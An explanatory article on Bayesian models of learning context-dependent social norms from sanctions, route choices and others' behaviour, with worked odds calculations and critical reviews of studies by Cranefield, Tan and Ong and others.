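# Bayesian learning of context-dependent norms from rewards, punishments and others' behaviour

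## How observations can change the probability of a norm

Norm learning means working out which rules a community treats as binding by watching what its members do and how they react to one another. People do this when they change jobs, marry into a family or move abroad. Researchers in psychology, robotics and multi-agent systems (groups of interacting programs or robots) have tried to describe the process precisely enough for a machine to do it. In the Bayesian approach, the learner treats each possible rule as a hypothesis, gives it a probability, and raises or lowers that probability as evidence comes in.

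*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a new staff member's first day at a care home. The home has unwritten expectations about where to walk without disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. The newcomer has to learn these from other people's conduct, corrections and reprimands, and colleagues expect this to happen fairly quickly. But nobody can observe a rule directly. A nurse who walks around the edge of the common room may be following a rule, acting on a personal preference or taking the shortest way to the kitchen.

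### What a newcomer has to find out

A norm is a rule that a community treats as binding and that separates acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), norms vary with the person and the situation, so someone who enters a community has to learn whom each rule covers, when it applies and what happens to people who break it. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, represent a norm as a function that takes the history of an agent's behaviour and returns 0 for compliance and 1 for violation. Unlike a locked door, a norm against using an unlocked door leaves people physically able to walk through it and take the consequences.

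Much of what norms require is also arbitrary. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, mention handshakes, eating with the right hand and wearing black at funerals. These customs could have been different, so a newcomer can't work them out from good sense and good will alone.

An obligation is what members must do under a norm, a prohibition is what they must not do, and a permission is what they may do. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with these notions, needs only one of them to define the others. In the traditional scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, an act is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if there is no such obligation. An obligation to take off one's shoes is the same rule as a prohibition on keeping them on. If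 neither taking them off nor keeping them on is obligatory, the choice is optional, which is what "there is no rule about shoes" means. People can break an obligation without abolishing it, so one person in outdoor shoes does not refute a shoe rule the way a single floating stone would refute the claim that all stones sink. This is a large part of why norm learning needs probabilities.

A sanction is a visible response to behaviour. Scoldings, fines and cold silences are negative sanctions, while praise and smiles are positive ones. Leibo and colleagues stress that sanctions also show bystanders what counts as acceptable, and newcomers are bystanders most of the time. But Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that people tend to sanction through silence, avoidance or exclusion, none of which identifies the broken rule.

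Some punishments have nothing to do with a norm. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) allows for agents that punish others out of malice or because of private values, and its learner cannot tell these punishments from real sanctions. The paper does assume that the learner can recognise a punishment, just as someone who sees a police officer hand over a ticket knows that there has been an offence but not which one.

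A norm's context is the set of conditions under which it applies. Leibo and colleagues distinguish the immediate situation, the identities and roles of the people in it, and the surrounding culture. For example, loud talk that is welcome outdoors is rude in a cinema, a judge may do things in court that a litigant may not, and smiling at a stranger can seem warm in one society and flirtatious in another. Recent events can also matter. In Oldenburg and Tan's simulated world, agents in the role of cleaner have no duty to clean the river until more than 30% of it is dirty, and then they must clean it within 20 time steps.

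### What people do and what others expect of them

Social psychologists distinguish two kinds of norm, and a learner that confuses them will make mistakes. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) calls them descriptive and injunctive norms. A descriptive norm is what most people do, while an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of, backed by the prospect of sanctions. The two are easy to confuse because people usually do what their community approves of. But most of an office may go to lunch at half past twelve without anyone minding a colleague who goes at two.

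Cialdini and colleagues used littering to separate the influence of what people disapprove of from the influence of what people do, because disapproval of littering is widespread but the amount of litter varies from place to place. In a hospital parking garage with no bins, they tucked a large handbill under the windscreen wiper of each car and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. The researchers strewed the floor with wrappers, cups and cigarette butts for some visitors and swept it clean for others. On the littered floor 41% of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% on the clean one. The gap was larger when an accomplice drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of the visitor (54% against 6%) than when the accomplice merely walked past (32% against 14%).

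The injunctive norm against littering was the same in all four conditions. But a newcomer who watched only the condition where the garage was already littered and the accomplice littered too would have seen more than half of the visitors litter, and could easily have concluded that there was no rule against it.

The effect of a single breach on other people's behaviour is less clear. In a second experiment, on an amusement park path, 18% of visitors littered when the path was clean and 10% when one handbill lay on it. The drop was not statistically significant, but it suggested that a lone piece of litter reminds people how clean the place is. FORRT's *Social Norms* summarises a later replication, which confirmed that clean and dirty surroundings influence littering but found that even one piece of litter can lead people to break the rule.

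In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) leave descriptive norms out of their model because anyone can learn them by direct observation. Injunctive norms are hidden, so a learner has to infer them. From here on, "norm" without an adjective means an injunctive norm. Machines can still confuse the two kinds. Wynn and colleagues found that language models copied a group's meaningless habits along with the rule that the group enforced.

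### Bayes' rule in two forms

Bayes' rule fixes how far an observation should move a belief. Applied to a candidate norm, meaning one rule in the set of possible rules that the learner considers, it reads:

P(norm | observation) = P(norm) × P(observation | norm) / P(observation)

The vertical bar means "given". P(norm) is the prior, the probability of the candidate norm before the observation. P(observation | norm) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this behaviour if the norm holds. The result on the left is the posterior, the probability of the norm given the behaviour, and it serves as the prior for the next observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the word "likelihood" unfortunate, and the word does make it easy to mistake the likelihood for the probability of the norm.

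P(observation) is the overall probability of the behaviour, whether or not the norm holds. With only two hypotheses, "norm" and "no norm", it is the sum of two products:

P(observation) = P(norm) × P(observation | norm) + P(no norm) × P(observation | no norm)

The second form of the rule uses odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of another. A probability of 0.30 for the norm and 0.70 for no norm gives odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. In this form the overall probability of the behaviour cancels out:

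posterior odds = prior odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norm)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the norm, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If the behaviour is equally probable whether or not the norm holds, the ratio is 1 and the probability doesn't change, however striking the behaviour is. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

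Cranefield and colleagues chose odds because the first form needs a complete list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. Norms do not meet this requirement, since several can hold at once and some are indistinguishable in practice. For example, if only two routes lead to a destination, banning one has the same effect as requiring the other. With odds, the learner can compare each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms, without considering the other candidates.

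### Shoes at the door

Suppose a lodger moves into a shared house and wonders whether it has a rule that people take off their shoes at the door. The lodger starts with a prior probability of 0.30 that it does, based on experience of other houses. All the numbers in this example are invented.

On the first evening somebody comes in and takes their shoes off. The lodger reckons that this would happen with probability 0.8 if there were a rule, since people sometimes forget or do not care, and with probability 0.3 if there were none, since some people like to be in socks. The first form of Bayes' rule gives

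0.30 × 0.8 / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 = 0.53

Then a visitor arrives and keeps their shoes on. The probabilities of this are one minus the earlier pair, or 0.2 if there is a rule and 0.7 if there isn't, so the lodger's belief in the rule falls to 0.25, below its starting value. One of the residents then scolds the visitor. The lodger assumes that a resident would scold someone wearing shoes with probability 0.4 if there were a rule, because people often don't object to violations, and with probability 0.02 if there were none. The scolding therefore raises the lodger's belief to 0.87.

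| Observation | Probability with the rule | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Someone takes their shoes off | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.67 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| A visitor keeps their shoes on | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| A resident scolds the visitor | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 6.53 | 0.87 |

An observation multiplies the odds that a rule exists by the ratio of its probability with the rule to its probability without it. A scolding for wearing shoes indoors is less likely than not even if there is a rule, but it is so unlikely without one that it multiplies the odds by 20. Keeping one's shoes on is ordinary behaviour without a rule and not rare with one, so it divides the odds by only 3.5. Together, the breach and the scolding multiply the odds by about 5.7. The lodger learns more from one scolded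 breach than from one quiet act of compliance, but a little less than from two.

This result depends on the 0.02 probability of a scolding in a house with no rule. If the residents are irritable, or the visitor's shoes are caked in mud, a scolding is more likely even without a rule. Once that probability rises above about 0.11, the ratio drops below 3.5 and the scolding no longer fully offsets the breach as evidence against the rule. Silence is also evidence against the rule. If nobody had objected to the visitor, the ratio would have been 0.6 to 0.98, and the probability of the rule would have fallen from 0.25 to 0.17.

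People's judgements follow the same pattern. Tan and Ong told participants one story about a diner who left a tray on the table and another about a pedestrian who dropped crumpled paper in the street. Participants' belief in the corresponding norm fell after the breach and rose again when an onlooker asked the offender to put it right.

In this example, the distinction between habit and expectation depends on the probability of the behaviour without the rule. In a snowy country where nearly everyone takes off wet boots for comfort, that probability might be 0.8 rather than 0.3. The likelihood ratio for taking one's shoes off would then be 1, and seeing a hundred people in socks would not change the lodger's estimate of whether there is a rule. A learner that sets the probability of the behaviour without the rule too low will mistake local habits for obligations. Individual tastes cause a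 similar problem, because someone who enjoys being in socks looks the same as someone who is obeying a rule.

The prior still matters after three observations, since a lodger who had started at 0.05 would have ended at 0.45 on the same evidence. Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that people decide independently of one another, given whether the rule exists. The parking-garage experiment gives reason to doubt this, because people take their cue from what others seem to have done. Ten pairs of shoes in a hallway may reflect two decisions and eight imitations, and a learner that counts them as ten independent decisions will be overconfident.

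### Rules that hold only in some contexts

So far the hypothesis has been "do A". Real norms more often have the form "in context C, do A", and the condition affects how an observation changes the norm's probability. Suppose a plumber walks into a house with boots on and nobody objects. This counts heavily against the rule "everyone takes their shoes off". It does not change the probability of the rule "residents and guests take their shoes off", because a plumber is neither and would behave the same whether or not that rule held.

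Distinguishing contexts makes the list of candidate norms much longer. With five places and four roles, plus the options "any place" and "any role", a single rule about shoes becomes thirty. The list grows in a similar way in the experiments of Cranefield and colleagues, where agents travel between the 35 points of a network. Rules of the form "always visit this point at some stage" or "never visit it" give two candidates per point, or 70 in total. Rules of the form "after this point, you must (or must never) go on to that one" give two candidates for each of the 1,190 ordered pairs of different points, or 2,380 in total. The number grows even faster when the learner considers sets of rules. Oldenburg and Tan consider just 68 candidate norms, but these can form about 300 billion billion sets, far too many to check one by one, so their learner updates each norm separately.

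Anyone who builds a Bayesian norm learner therefore has to decide which norms are possible, how people behave if a norm holds, and how to represent context. The learner can never come to believe a norm that was left out, because a rule with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the learner sees. Cranefield and colleagues include every rule that a small formal language can express. The assumptions about behaviour determine the likelihoods. In the lodger's case these were guesses about forgetful guests and irritable residents, but a working model has to derive them from an account of how people choose their actions and when they punish.

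The most direct way to make norms depend on context is to write the context into each candidate norm, as a triggering event or a role. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, people instead act on a learned sense of what someone like them does in a situation like this one, so context shapes their behaviour from the start. They don't need a list of candidate rules to weigh, but they also have no estimate of how probable any particular rule is.

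## Updating the odds of a norm from sanctions and chosen routes

Before 2016, programs that learned norms by observation usually relied on one kind of evidence. Some used the events before a sanction, and others used the actions that people avoided or always took. Cranefield and colleagues combined both kinds in a single Bayesian learner. The four researchers had already worked on the separate methods, and much of their model addresses the weaknesses of those methods.

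### Mining the events before a sanction

In *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues describe a virtual park where agents walk, eat and sometimes drop litter. Some agents yell at those who litter. The learner recognises the yelling as a sanction but does not know the reason for it, so it collects the last three events before each sanction and counts the sequences that recur.

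In the worked example, eating followed by littering comes before all ten sanctions. Littering is the last event before five of them, and littering followed by eating also comes before five. With a threshold of 50%, all three sequences become candidate norms. The learner cannot tell from these counts whether the offence is littering in general or only littering after a meal, so it asks a neighbour whether each candidate is a norm.

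Obligations are harder to identify because the offence is something that did not happen. *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of tipping. A diner orders, eats, pays and leaves, and the waiter scolds them. The learner finds a sequence that the scolded visits have in common, such as "pay, leave", and then searches the visits without a scolding for longer sequences that contain it. It finds "pay, tip, leave", so the tip is probably the missing event. The simulated restaurant had 25 customers who tipped, 21 who did not and 4 waiters. Tipping was the only candidate in 5% of attempts when the learner looked at one event before each sanction, and in 85% when it looked at five.

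The method fails without sanctions. When the simulated waiters stopped punishing at step 300, agents began to drop the tipping norm around step 400, and by step 500 none of them had it. A later paper by the same team, *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (2013), points out that the learner also deletes a norm that everyone accepts and follows, because there are no sanctions to see. The learner may then break the norm, get punished and have to learn it again.

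### Inferring rules from what people avoid

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) identify norms without using sanctions in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, first presented at a workshop in 2013. One example is a trip from Aberdeen to Paris in a society that forbids changing planes in London. The learner, which knows the possible itineraries, infers a traveller's destination from their movements (plan recognition) and then generates the other ways of getting there. If the traveller could have connected in London but went another way, changing planes there becomes a candidate prohibition. If every traveller passes through a certain place, doing so becomes a candidate obligation.

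The learner starts with a list of all possible obligations and removes each one that a journey fails to meet. It removes a prohibition as soon as somebody does the forbidden thing. This works only if nobody ever breaks a norm, because the learner permanently removes an obligation if even one traveller skips the required stop. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore propose an extension that counts the evidence for and against every possible norm and accepts a norm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Cranefield and colleagues judged that this extension needs too much memory for any domain of reasonable size.

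Even when everyone complies, the method can infer norms that do not exist. After only a few journeys, coincidences look like obligations. A place that people can reach only through forbidden places looks forbidden too. People also avoid slow or expensive routes when no norm forbids them.

### Six kinds of rule for a traveller

Cranefield and colleagues represent the world as a graph whose points are situations and links are actions. A plan is a route from a starting point to a destination, and a norm restricts the route in one of six ways.

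| Form | What it requires | When a route breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| eventually(n) | Visit point n at some stage | At the end, if the route never reached n |
| never(n) | Stay away from n | At each visit to n |
| next(c, n) | After c, go straight to n | At the next step, if it leads elsewhere |
| not next(c, n) | After c, do not go straight to n | At the next step, if it leads to n |
| eventually(c, n) | After c, visit n at some later stage | At the end, if n has not followed c |
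| never(c, n) | After c, stay away from n | At each later visit to n |

The forms that mention c are conditional. Their context is an earlier event, so the norm applies only once the traveller has reached c. In a hospital, "after the isolation ward, go straight to the washroom" would be a next norm, and "after the isolation ward, stay out of the kitchen" a conditional never norm.

An observation consists of a stretch of somebody's route and a record of the steps at which the learner saw a sanction. For each candidate norm, the learner multiplies the odds against "no norm" by two likelihood ratios:

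new odds = old odds × P(sanctions | norm) / P(sanctions | no norm) × P(route | norm) / P(route | no norm)

Every candidate norm starts with odds of 0.5. The exact value hardly matters, because the learner ranks the candidates and follows a fixed number from the top of the list, which may include norms whose odds are below 1. Cranefield and colleagues call this conservative, since the learner may give up some permitted routes to avoid punishment.

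### How much a sanction counts

The sanction likelihood depends on three probabilities, which are the same for the whole community. Somebody notices a violation with probability p_obs, and a noticed violation draws a sanction with probability p_sanc. Punishments unrelated to any norm occur with probability p_pun at any step. The experiments set these to 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01.

| | Learner sees a sanction | Learner sees no sanction |
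|---|---|---|
| The step breaks the candidate norm | p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc = 0.980 | (1 − p_pun) × (1 − p_obs × p_sanc) = 0.0197 |
| The step does not break it | p_pun = 0.01 | 1 − p_pun = 0.99 |

If there are no norms, no step can break one, so the bottom row gives the probabilities under "no norm" for every step. A sanctioned violation therefore multiplies the odds of the candidate norm by 0.980/0.01, or about 98. An unsanctioned violation divides them by 0.99/0.0197, or about 50. If a step does not break the candidate norm, both hypotheses give the same probabilities, so the odds do not change. This holds even if the traveller is punished, for example for some other offence.

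One sanction usually supports several candidate norms. Suppose a traveller goes from a to b and somebody punishes them on arrival. The odds rise by a factor of 98 for "never visit b", "after a, do not go straight to b", "after a, stay away from b" and every norm that requires some other next step after a. If a second traveller then reaches b from another direction and nobody objects, the odds of "never visit b" fall by a factor of 50. The odds of the conditional norms don't change, because this traveller never passed through a. The learner uses such differences to work out that a rule depends on what came before.

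These factors assume a community that punishes 98% of violations on the spot. If it punished only one violation in ten, a punished violation would still multiply the odds by about 11, but an unpunished one would divide them by only 1.1. An unpunished violation is strong evidence against a norm only where people reliably punish violations. Oldenburg and Tan note that sanctions also motivate people to comply, but in this model they are only evidence. To reason about punishers' motives, a learner needs a richer model than the single number p_pun.

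### How much a route counts

To judge a route, the learner needs a theory of how people choose one. In this model, a traveller lists all the plans that lead to the destination and then decides whether to respect the norm. With probability p_comp, the compliance rate, they choose at random among the plans that do not break it. Otherwise they choose at random among all the plans. If all plans are equally attractive, as in the experiments, the likelihood is

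P(route | norm) = p_comp × (compliant plans containing the route / all compliant plans) + (1 − p_comp) × (plans containing the route / all plans)

Under "no norm", only the last fraction remains.

Suppose four routes lead to a destination, two of them pass through b, and the candidate norm is "never visit b". The compliance rate is 0.99. A traveller picks one of the routes that avoid b. With the norm, the probability of that choice is 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/4, or 0.4975. Without it, the probability is 0.25, so the journey roughly doubles the odds of the norm. If the traveller had gone through b, the probability with the norm would have been 0.01 × 1/4. The odds would then have fallen to a hundredth of their previous value, and it would take about seven compliant journeys to restore them.

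The compliant journeys are evidence for the norm because the traveller could have chosen a route through b. If no route to the destination passed through b, the ratio would be 1 and avoiding b would not change the odds. If every route passed through b, then under the model's assumptions a compliant traveller would have given up the trip, so making it counts as breaking the norm.

A breach multiplies this part of the odds by 1 − p_comp, however many routes there are. Combining this factor with the sanction factors gives the following results for the four-route example.

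| What the traveller does | Change in odds if 99% comply | Change in odds if 70% comply |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids b | × 2.0 | × 1.7 |
| Goes through b and gets a sanction | × 0.98 | × 29 |
| Goes through b and gets no sanction | ÷ 5,000 | ÷ 170 |

When almost everyone complies with norms, a punished breach barely changes the odds that the norm exists, because the punishment would be about as surprising without the norm as the breach would be with it. When three in ten people ignore norms, the breach is unsurprising even if the norm exists, so the punishment raises the odds much more. The learner therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the compliance rate to interpret a punishment.

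### Results on a network of 35 points

The experiments used a random network of 35 points and seven real norms, which the simulated traveller knew but the learner did not. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) later reused the code. In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, they describe the network as a tree and count 1,932 candidate norms. That is fewer than the full set of combinations for 35 points, and neither paper explains why.

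Different norms can have the same effect, so Cranefield and colleagues scored the learner's behaviour rather than the wording of the norms it inferred. Precision is the share of the learner's routes, chosen under its inferred norms, that comply with the real norms, so it is low when the learner breaks rules. Recall is the share of the routes complying with the real norms that the learner would still consider taking, so it is low when the learner forbids itself too much.

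The researchers compared their learner with sanction mining and with the threshold version of Oren and Meneguzzi's method. All three received the same kind of data, including sanctions. The table gives precision and recall after 20 observations, as percentages averaged over 50 repetitions.

| Violation rate | Bayesian learner: precision / recall | Sanction mining: precision / recall | Plan recognition: precision / recall |
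|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64.8 / 95.5 | 45.0 / 5.2 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67.4 / 85.1 | 5.0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62.3 / 81.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 56.8 / 74.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The "violation rate" is the probability that a traveller ignores the norms when choosing a route. The name is slightly misleading, because such a traveller may still comply by luck. At 100%, every traveller ignores the norms, so routes carry no information about them. The Bayesian learner can then learn only from sanctions, but it still reaches a recall of 74%.

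The learner's precision is less impressive. At a violation rate of 1%, about a third of the routes it would take break a real norm. Precision was already 62.6% after a single observation, and nineteen more observations added only about two percentage points. Recall rose from 43% to 96% over the same observations, so the learner mostly found out which routes it did not need to avoid. Cranefield and colleagues give no score for a traveller who ignores norms altogether. Such a traveller would have perfect recall by definition, but without its precision for comparison, it is hard to say how much learning helped.

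Sanction mining did best at a 1% violation rate, although more violations should give it more to learn from. Plan recognition scored zero even at that rate, although it should cope when nearly everyone complies. Cranefield and colleagues attribute the poor results to both methods inferring many more norms than theirs and forbidding almost everything. Plan recognition did infer more norms, 25 to 27 against the Bayesian learner's 18, but sanction mining averaged only 8 to 17, so its problem must be which norms it picked.

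The comparison also favours the Bayesian learner because the simulated travellers chose their routes by exactly the procedure that its likelihood assumes, and the real norms came from its own list of six forms, which the other methods' norm languages do not match. Oren and Meneguzzi had warned that their basic method finds many false obligations when given only a few journeys. The results are good evidence that 20 observations can be enough for a Bayesian learner when its assumptions hold, but weaker evidence about what the other methods could do with more data.

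In a separate set of runs with 100 observations, the researchers tested the learner with and without sanctions. Precision and recall both rose quickly over the first ten observations and slowly after that. The paper is inconsistent about how sanctions affected recall. It reports that sanctions improved precision but lowered recall in the run with a 30% violation rate, possibly because unrelated punishments made permitted routes look forbidden, but it concludes that sanctions substantially improve recall. A 2015 extended abstract by Cranefield and colleagues, which summarises earlier experiments, also reports better recall with sanctions, so the sentence in the conclusion may be left over from that version. The detailed account of the 30% run is the safer source for the 2016 results.

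### Norms that behaviour cannot tell apart

If the only roads from a lead to b and c, forbidding b after a has the same effect as requiring c after a. Every observation, including any sanction, is equally likely under both norms, so their odds stay equal no matter how long the learner watches.

This does no harm while the network stays the same, because a learner that follows either norm behaves correctly. It matters if somebody opens a third road from a, because the prohibition permits the new road, the obligation does not, and nothing the learner saw earlier helps it decide which norm is right. The learner could find out by asking somebody, which is one reason Savarimuthu and colleagues had their agents check candidate norms with a neighbour.

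Considering one norm at a time also has a drawback. Seven norms held in the experiments, so every single-norm hypothesis the learner considered was false. This causes little trouble with sanctions, because a punishment for breaking one norm doesn't change the odds of most others. It causes more trouble with routes. If a real prohibition keeps people away from b, they also stay away from places behind b, which raises the odds of a prohibition on those places too. Cranefield and colleagues argue that ranking single norms is still a useful first step. Inferring whole systems of norms is a harder problem that has its own models.

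Other assumptions restrict where the model can be used. The learner has to know the traveller's goal and the plans available to them. It can give plans different weights, but if it does not know that one road is full of potholes, it will treat an ordinary preference for another road as evidence of a prohibition. It also assumes that any sanction comes immediately after the step that caused it, so it would treat a parking fine that arrives by post as evidence about whatever the driver was doing when it arrived. Without this assumption, the learner would have to consider every way of matching sanctions to earlier violations.

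### Sampling norms from a language too large to list

The 2016 learner tracks the odds of each candidate norm, so it needs a full list of candidates in advance. Nobody can write that list if a norm can contain a chain of conditions of any length, such as "if someone has moved a red block here, and then a green one there, put the next block in zone 2". Cranefield and Dhiman replaced the list with a grammar, a set of rules for building norms out of parts.

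Each rule in the grammar has a probability, and a norm's prior is the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it. "No norm" has a prior of 0.5. Short conditions get more probability than long ones, and general terms such as "any colour" get more than specific ones. The grammar can produce infinitely many norms, but complicated ones have very low priors.

The learner explores them by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that wander at random through a set of possibilities and spend more time on the probable ones. The version here is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

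1. Build a random norm from the grammar.
2. Pick a random part of it and replace that part with a newly generated one, which gives a proposed norm.
3. Calculate the acceptance ratio r, which compares the proposed norm with the current one.
4. Move to the proposed norm with probability r, or with certainty if r is 1 or more. Otherwise stay.
5. Return to step 2 and repeat thousands of times.

The acceptance ratio is

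r = [P(new) × P(observations | new) × J(old | new)] / [P(old) × P(observations | old) × J(new | old)]

J(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new norm from the old one, and it corrects for norms that the random replacements reach unusually often. The probability of the observations cancels out, as it does with odds, so the learner never has to add up the probabilities of infinitely many norms. After enough steps, the share of time the chain spends on a norm approaches the norm's posterior. Cranefield and Dhiman added a penalty that divides a norm's prior by ten if the norm explains the observations no better than "no norm" does, which steers the search towards norms relevant to the task.

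The main test involved a simulated robot arm that had to clear five blocks from part of a table and could put each one in any of three zones. If there is no norm, each zone has a probability of one third. If an obligation leaves only one zone, a compliant move has probability 1, so each such move is three times as likely with the norm as without it. Under the true norm, after putting a red block in zone 1, the robot had to put the next block in zone 2, but it was allowed to put square blocks in zone 3. In this language, a permission is an explicit exception to another rule, rather than just the absence of a prohibition.

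Cranefield and Dhiman varied the share of runs in which the robot ignored the norm from 0 to 55%, with three trials at each level. Up to about 25%, the norm with the highest posterior was the true one or one with the same effect. At higher levels, "no norm" sometimes had a higher posterior than the true norm, which is reasonable when the robot ignores the norm so often. Across all levels, the learner's behaviour had precision between 77% and 98% and recall between 88% and 98%. But the norm is an obligation that applies only after a red block is placed in zone 1. If one of the five blocks were red, a robot that placed blocks at random would break the norm in fewer than one run in five, so a high score does not show that the learner has found the norm.

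The method also ran on the 2016 travel problem, where it is possible to list the candidates. At a violation rate of 1%, it had slightly higher precision than the original learner (67.8% against 64.8%) and lower recall (89.9% against 95.5%). At 30%, it was somewhat worse on both. Sampling is therefore a little less accurate on small problems, but it can handle languages that the original learner cannot.

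A more serious weakness is that the chains did not converge. Cranefield and Dhiman ran ten chains of 4,800 steps in each trial and compared them using a standard statistic that should fall towards 1 as the chains come to agree. It rose from 1.05 to 1.24 as they examined longer stretches, so the time a chain spends on a norm is not yet a reliable estimate of that norm's probability. The procedure still works as a search, because the learner can calculate the prior times likelihood exactly for each norm the chains visit and pick the norm with the highest value.

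The grammar also helps the learner choose between norms that have identical effects. If the only green block on the table is square, "no green squares in zone 1" and "no green blocks in zone 1" restrict the robot in the same way. No observation of this task can separate them, but the prior favours the more general wording. That is a sensible default, but it is not evidence of which rule the community actually has, and the two rules will have different effects if a green block of another shape is added.

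### Looking for norms in news reports

All these tests used simulated societies, but Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, applied the odds method to human society. GDELT is a database of events that software extracts from news reports. The researchers used reports from June 2018 to June 2019 to assemble 513,906 sequences of events between pairs of governments, such as consultations, threats and offers of cooperation. Governments have no known list of plans, so the researchers trained a statistical model on the same sequences to estimate how probable each event would be without norms.

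The learner found 173 norms more probable than "no norm", 154 of them conditional obligations. The norm with the highest odds was an obligation for governments to consult each other, followed by an obligation to respond to a consultation with another. To check the top norm, the researchers generated 58 artificial data sets from the model without norms. Adding the norm improved the fit to the real data more than it did for any of the artificial sets.

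It is doubtful that this is a norm in the sense of a binding rule. Governments met the supposed obligation to consult only 22.5% of the time, and only about one violation in ninety drew a sanction. Murali and colleagues take the sanctions as a reason to consider these patterns truly normative, though they want social scientists to check. But governments criticise and threaten one another for many reasons, so the few hostile acts that followed missed consultations could easily have had other causes. The better fit is also weak evidence, because the version with the norm uses an extra statistical model trained only on sequences that contain a consultation. A habit of answering one meeting with another would improve the fit in the same way.

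## Telling a shared norm from a personal desire

Someone who carries a tray back to the kitchen hatch may be obeying a rule or may just like a tidy table. Cranefield and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their route-choice example by assuming that the learner already knows how attractive each route is to the traveller. A newcomer among strangers doesn't know what they like, and has to infer both their tastes and the local rules from the same behaviour.

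Tan and Ong assume that everyone in a setting shares its norms, while desires differ from person to person. If a cafeteria has a tray rule, it affects every diner, so a newcomer can pool all the diners' behaviour as evidence about the rule. But a newcomer who learns that one diner loves tidiness can infer little about whether the next one does.

### Why it helps to watch several people

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much pooling matters. Suppose 30% of diners like returning trays and do so 95% of the time, whether or not there is a rule. The other 70% return their trays 70% of the time if there is a rule and 10% of the time if there isn't. A stranger then returns a tray with probability 0.775 under a rule and 0.355 without one, so seeing a single return multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 2.2.

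The odds that there is a rule rise by a factor of about 50 if five different diners return their trays, but by a factor of only 1.5 if the same diner returns a tray five days in a row, which is less than after the first day. A reluctant diner would probably have skipped a day even under a rule, so a perfect record suggests someone who likes returning trays and would do it without a rule.

The calculation treats the diners' tastes as independent. If nearly everyone in the cafeteria was raised to be tidy, five returned trays are much weaker evidence of a rule.

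### A network of norms, desires and responses

Tan and Ong put this reasoning into a Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. There are two people, an actor who can follow or break a possible norm and a judge who can respond to a breach. The network has five yes-or-no variables:

- N: the norm exists.
- D1: the actor wants to do the act in question.
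- A1: the actor does it.
- D2: the judge wants the outcome of that act, such as a cleared table.
- A2: the judge steps in after a breach, for example by asking the actor to return the tray.

The network also includes the judge's own desire, because a person who rebukes someone may just want the table cleared. It does not include spite or other motives for punishing.

People might picture the effect of a norm in different ways, and Tan and Ong compare three of them.

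| Structure | Does the norm change what people want? | Does the norm change what people do, whatever they want? |
|---|---|---|
| Desire mediation | Yes | No |
| Joint effect | No | Yes |
| Fully connected | Yes | Yes |

Desire mediation corresponds to David Hume's view that only desires move people to act, so a "should" has no effect until it becomes a "want". The joint-effect structure is closer to Immanuel Kant's separation of duty from desire. In the fully connected structure, people partly come to want what the norm requires and also feel its pressure directly, for instance because they expect disapproval.

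After an act a1 and a response a2, the posterior in the fully connected structure is

P(N | a1, a2) ∝ P(N) × [Σ P(d1 | N) × P(a1 | d1, N)] × [Σ P(d2 | N) × P(a2 | d2, N)]

∝ means "is proportional to", because the formula leaves out the division by the overall probability of the observations. The first bracket covers the actor and the second the judge. Nobody can see desires, so each bracket sums over the cases where the person has the desire and where they don't, weighted by their probabilities. The joint-effect structure uses P(d) instead of P(d | N), because desires there do not depend on the norm. Desire mediation uses P(a | d) instead of P(a | d, N).

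Each additional person adds another bracketed factor to the product. Oldenburg and Tan later applied the same idea to communities of agents that plan ahead.

### Asking people about trays and litter

To test whether people reason like this, Tan and Ong recruited 200 participants in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Every participant read both the tray story and the litter story, in random order. For each story, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions, with 24 to 51 people in each condition.

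| Condition | What participants judged |
|---|---|
| A | How likely the norm and each desire are, and how likely each desire is if the norm does or does not exist |
| B | How likely each action is, given only the person's desire |
| C | How likely each action is, given only whether the norm exists |
| D | How likely each action is, given both |
| E | How likely the norm and the desires are after seeing what people did |

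Tan and Ong took the probabilities for the formula from the answers in conditions A to D. They then compared the resulting posteriors with the judgements that other participants gave in condition E.

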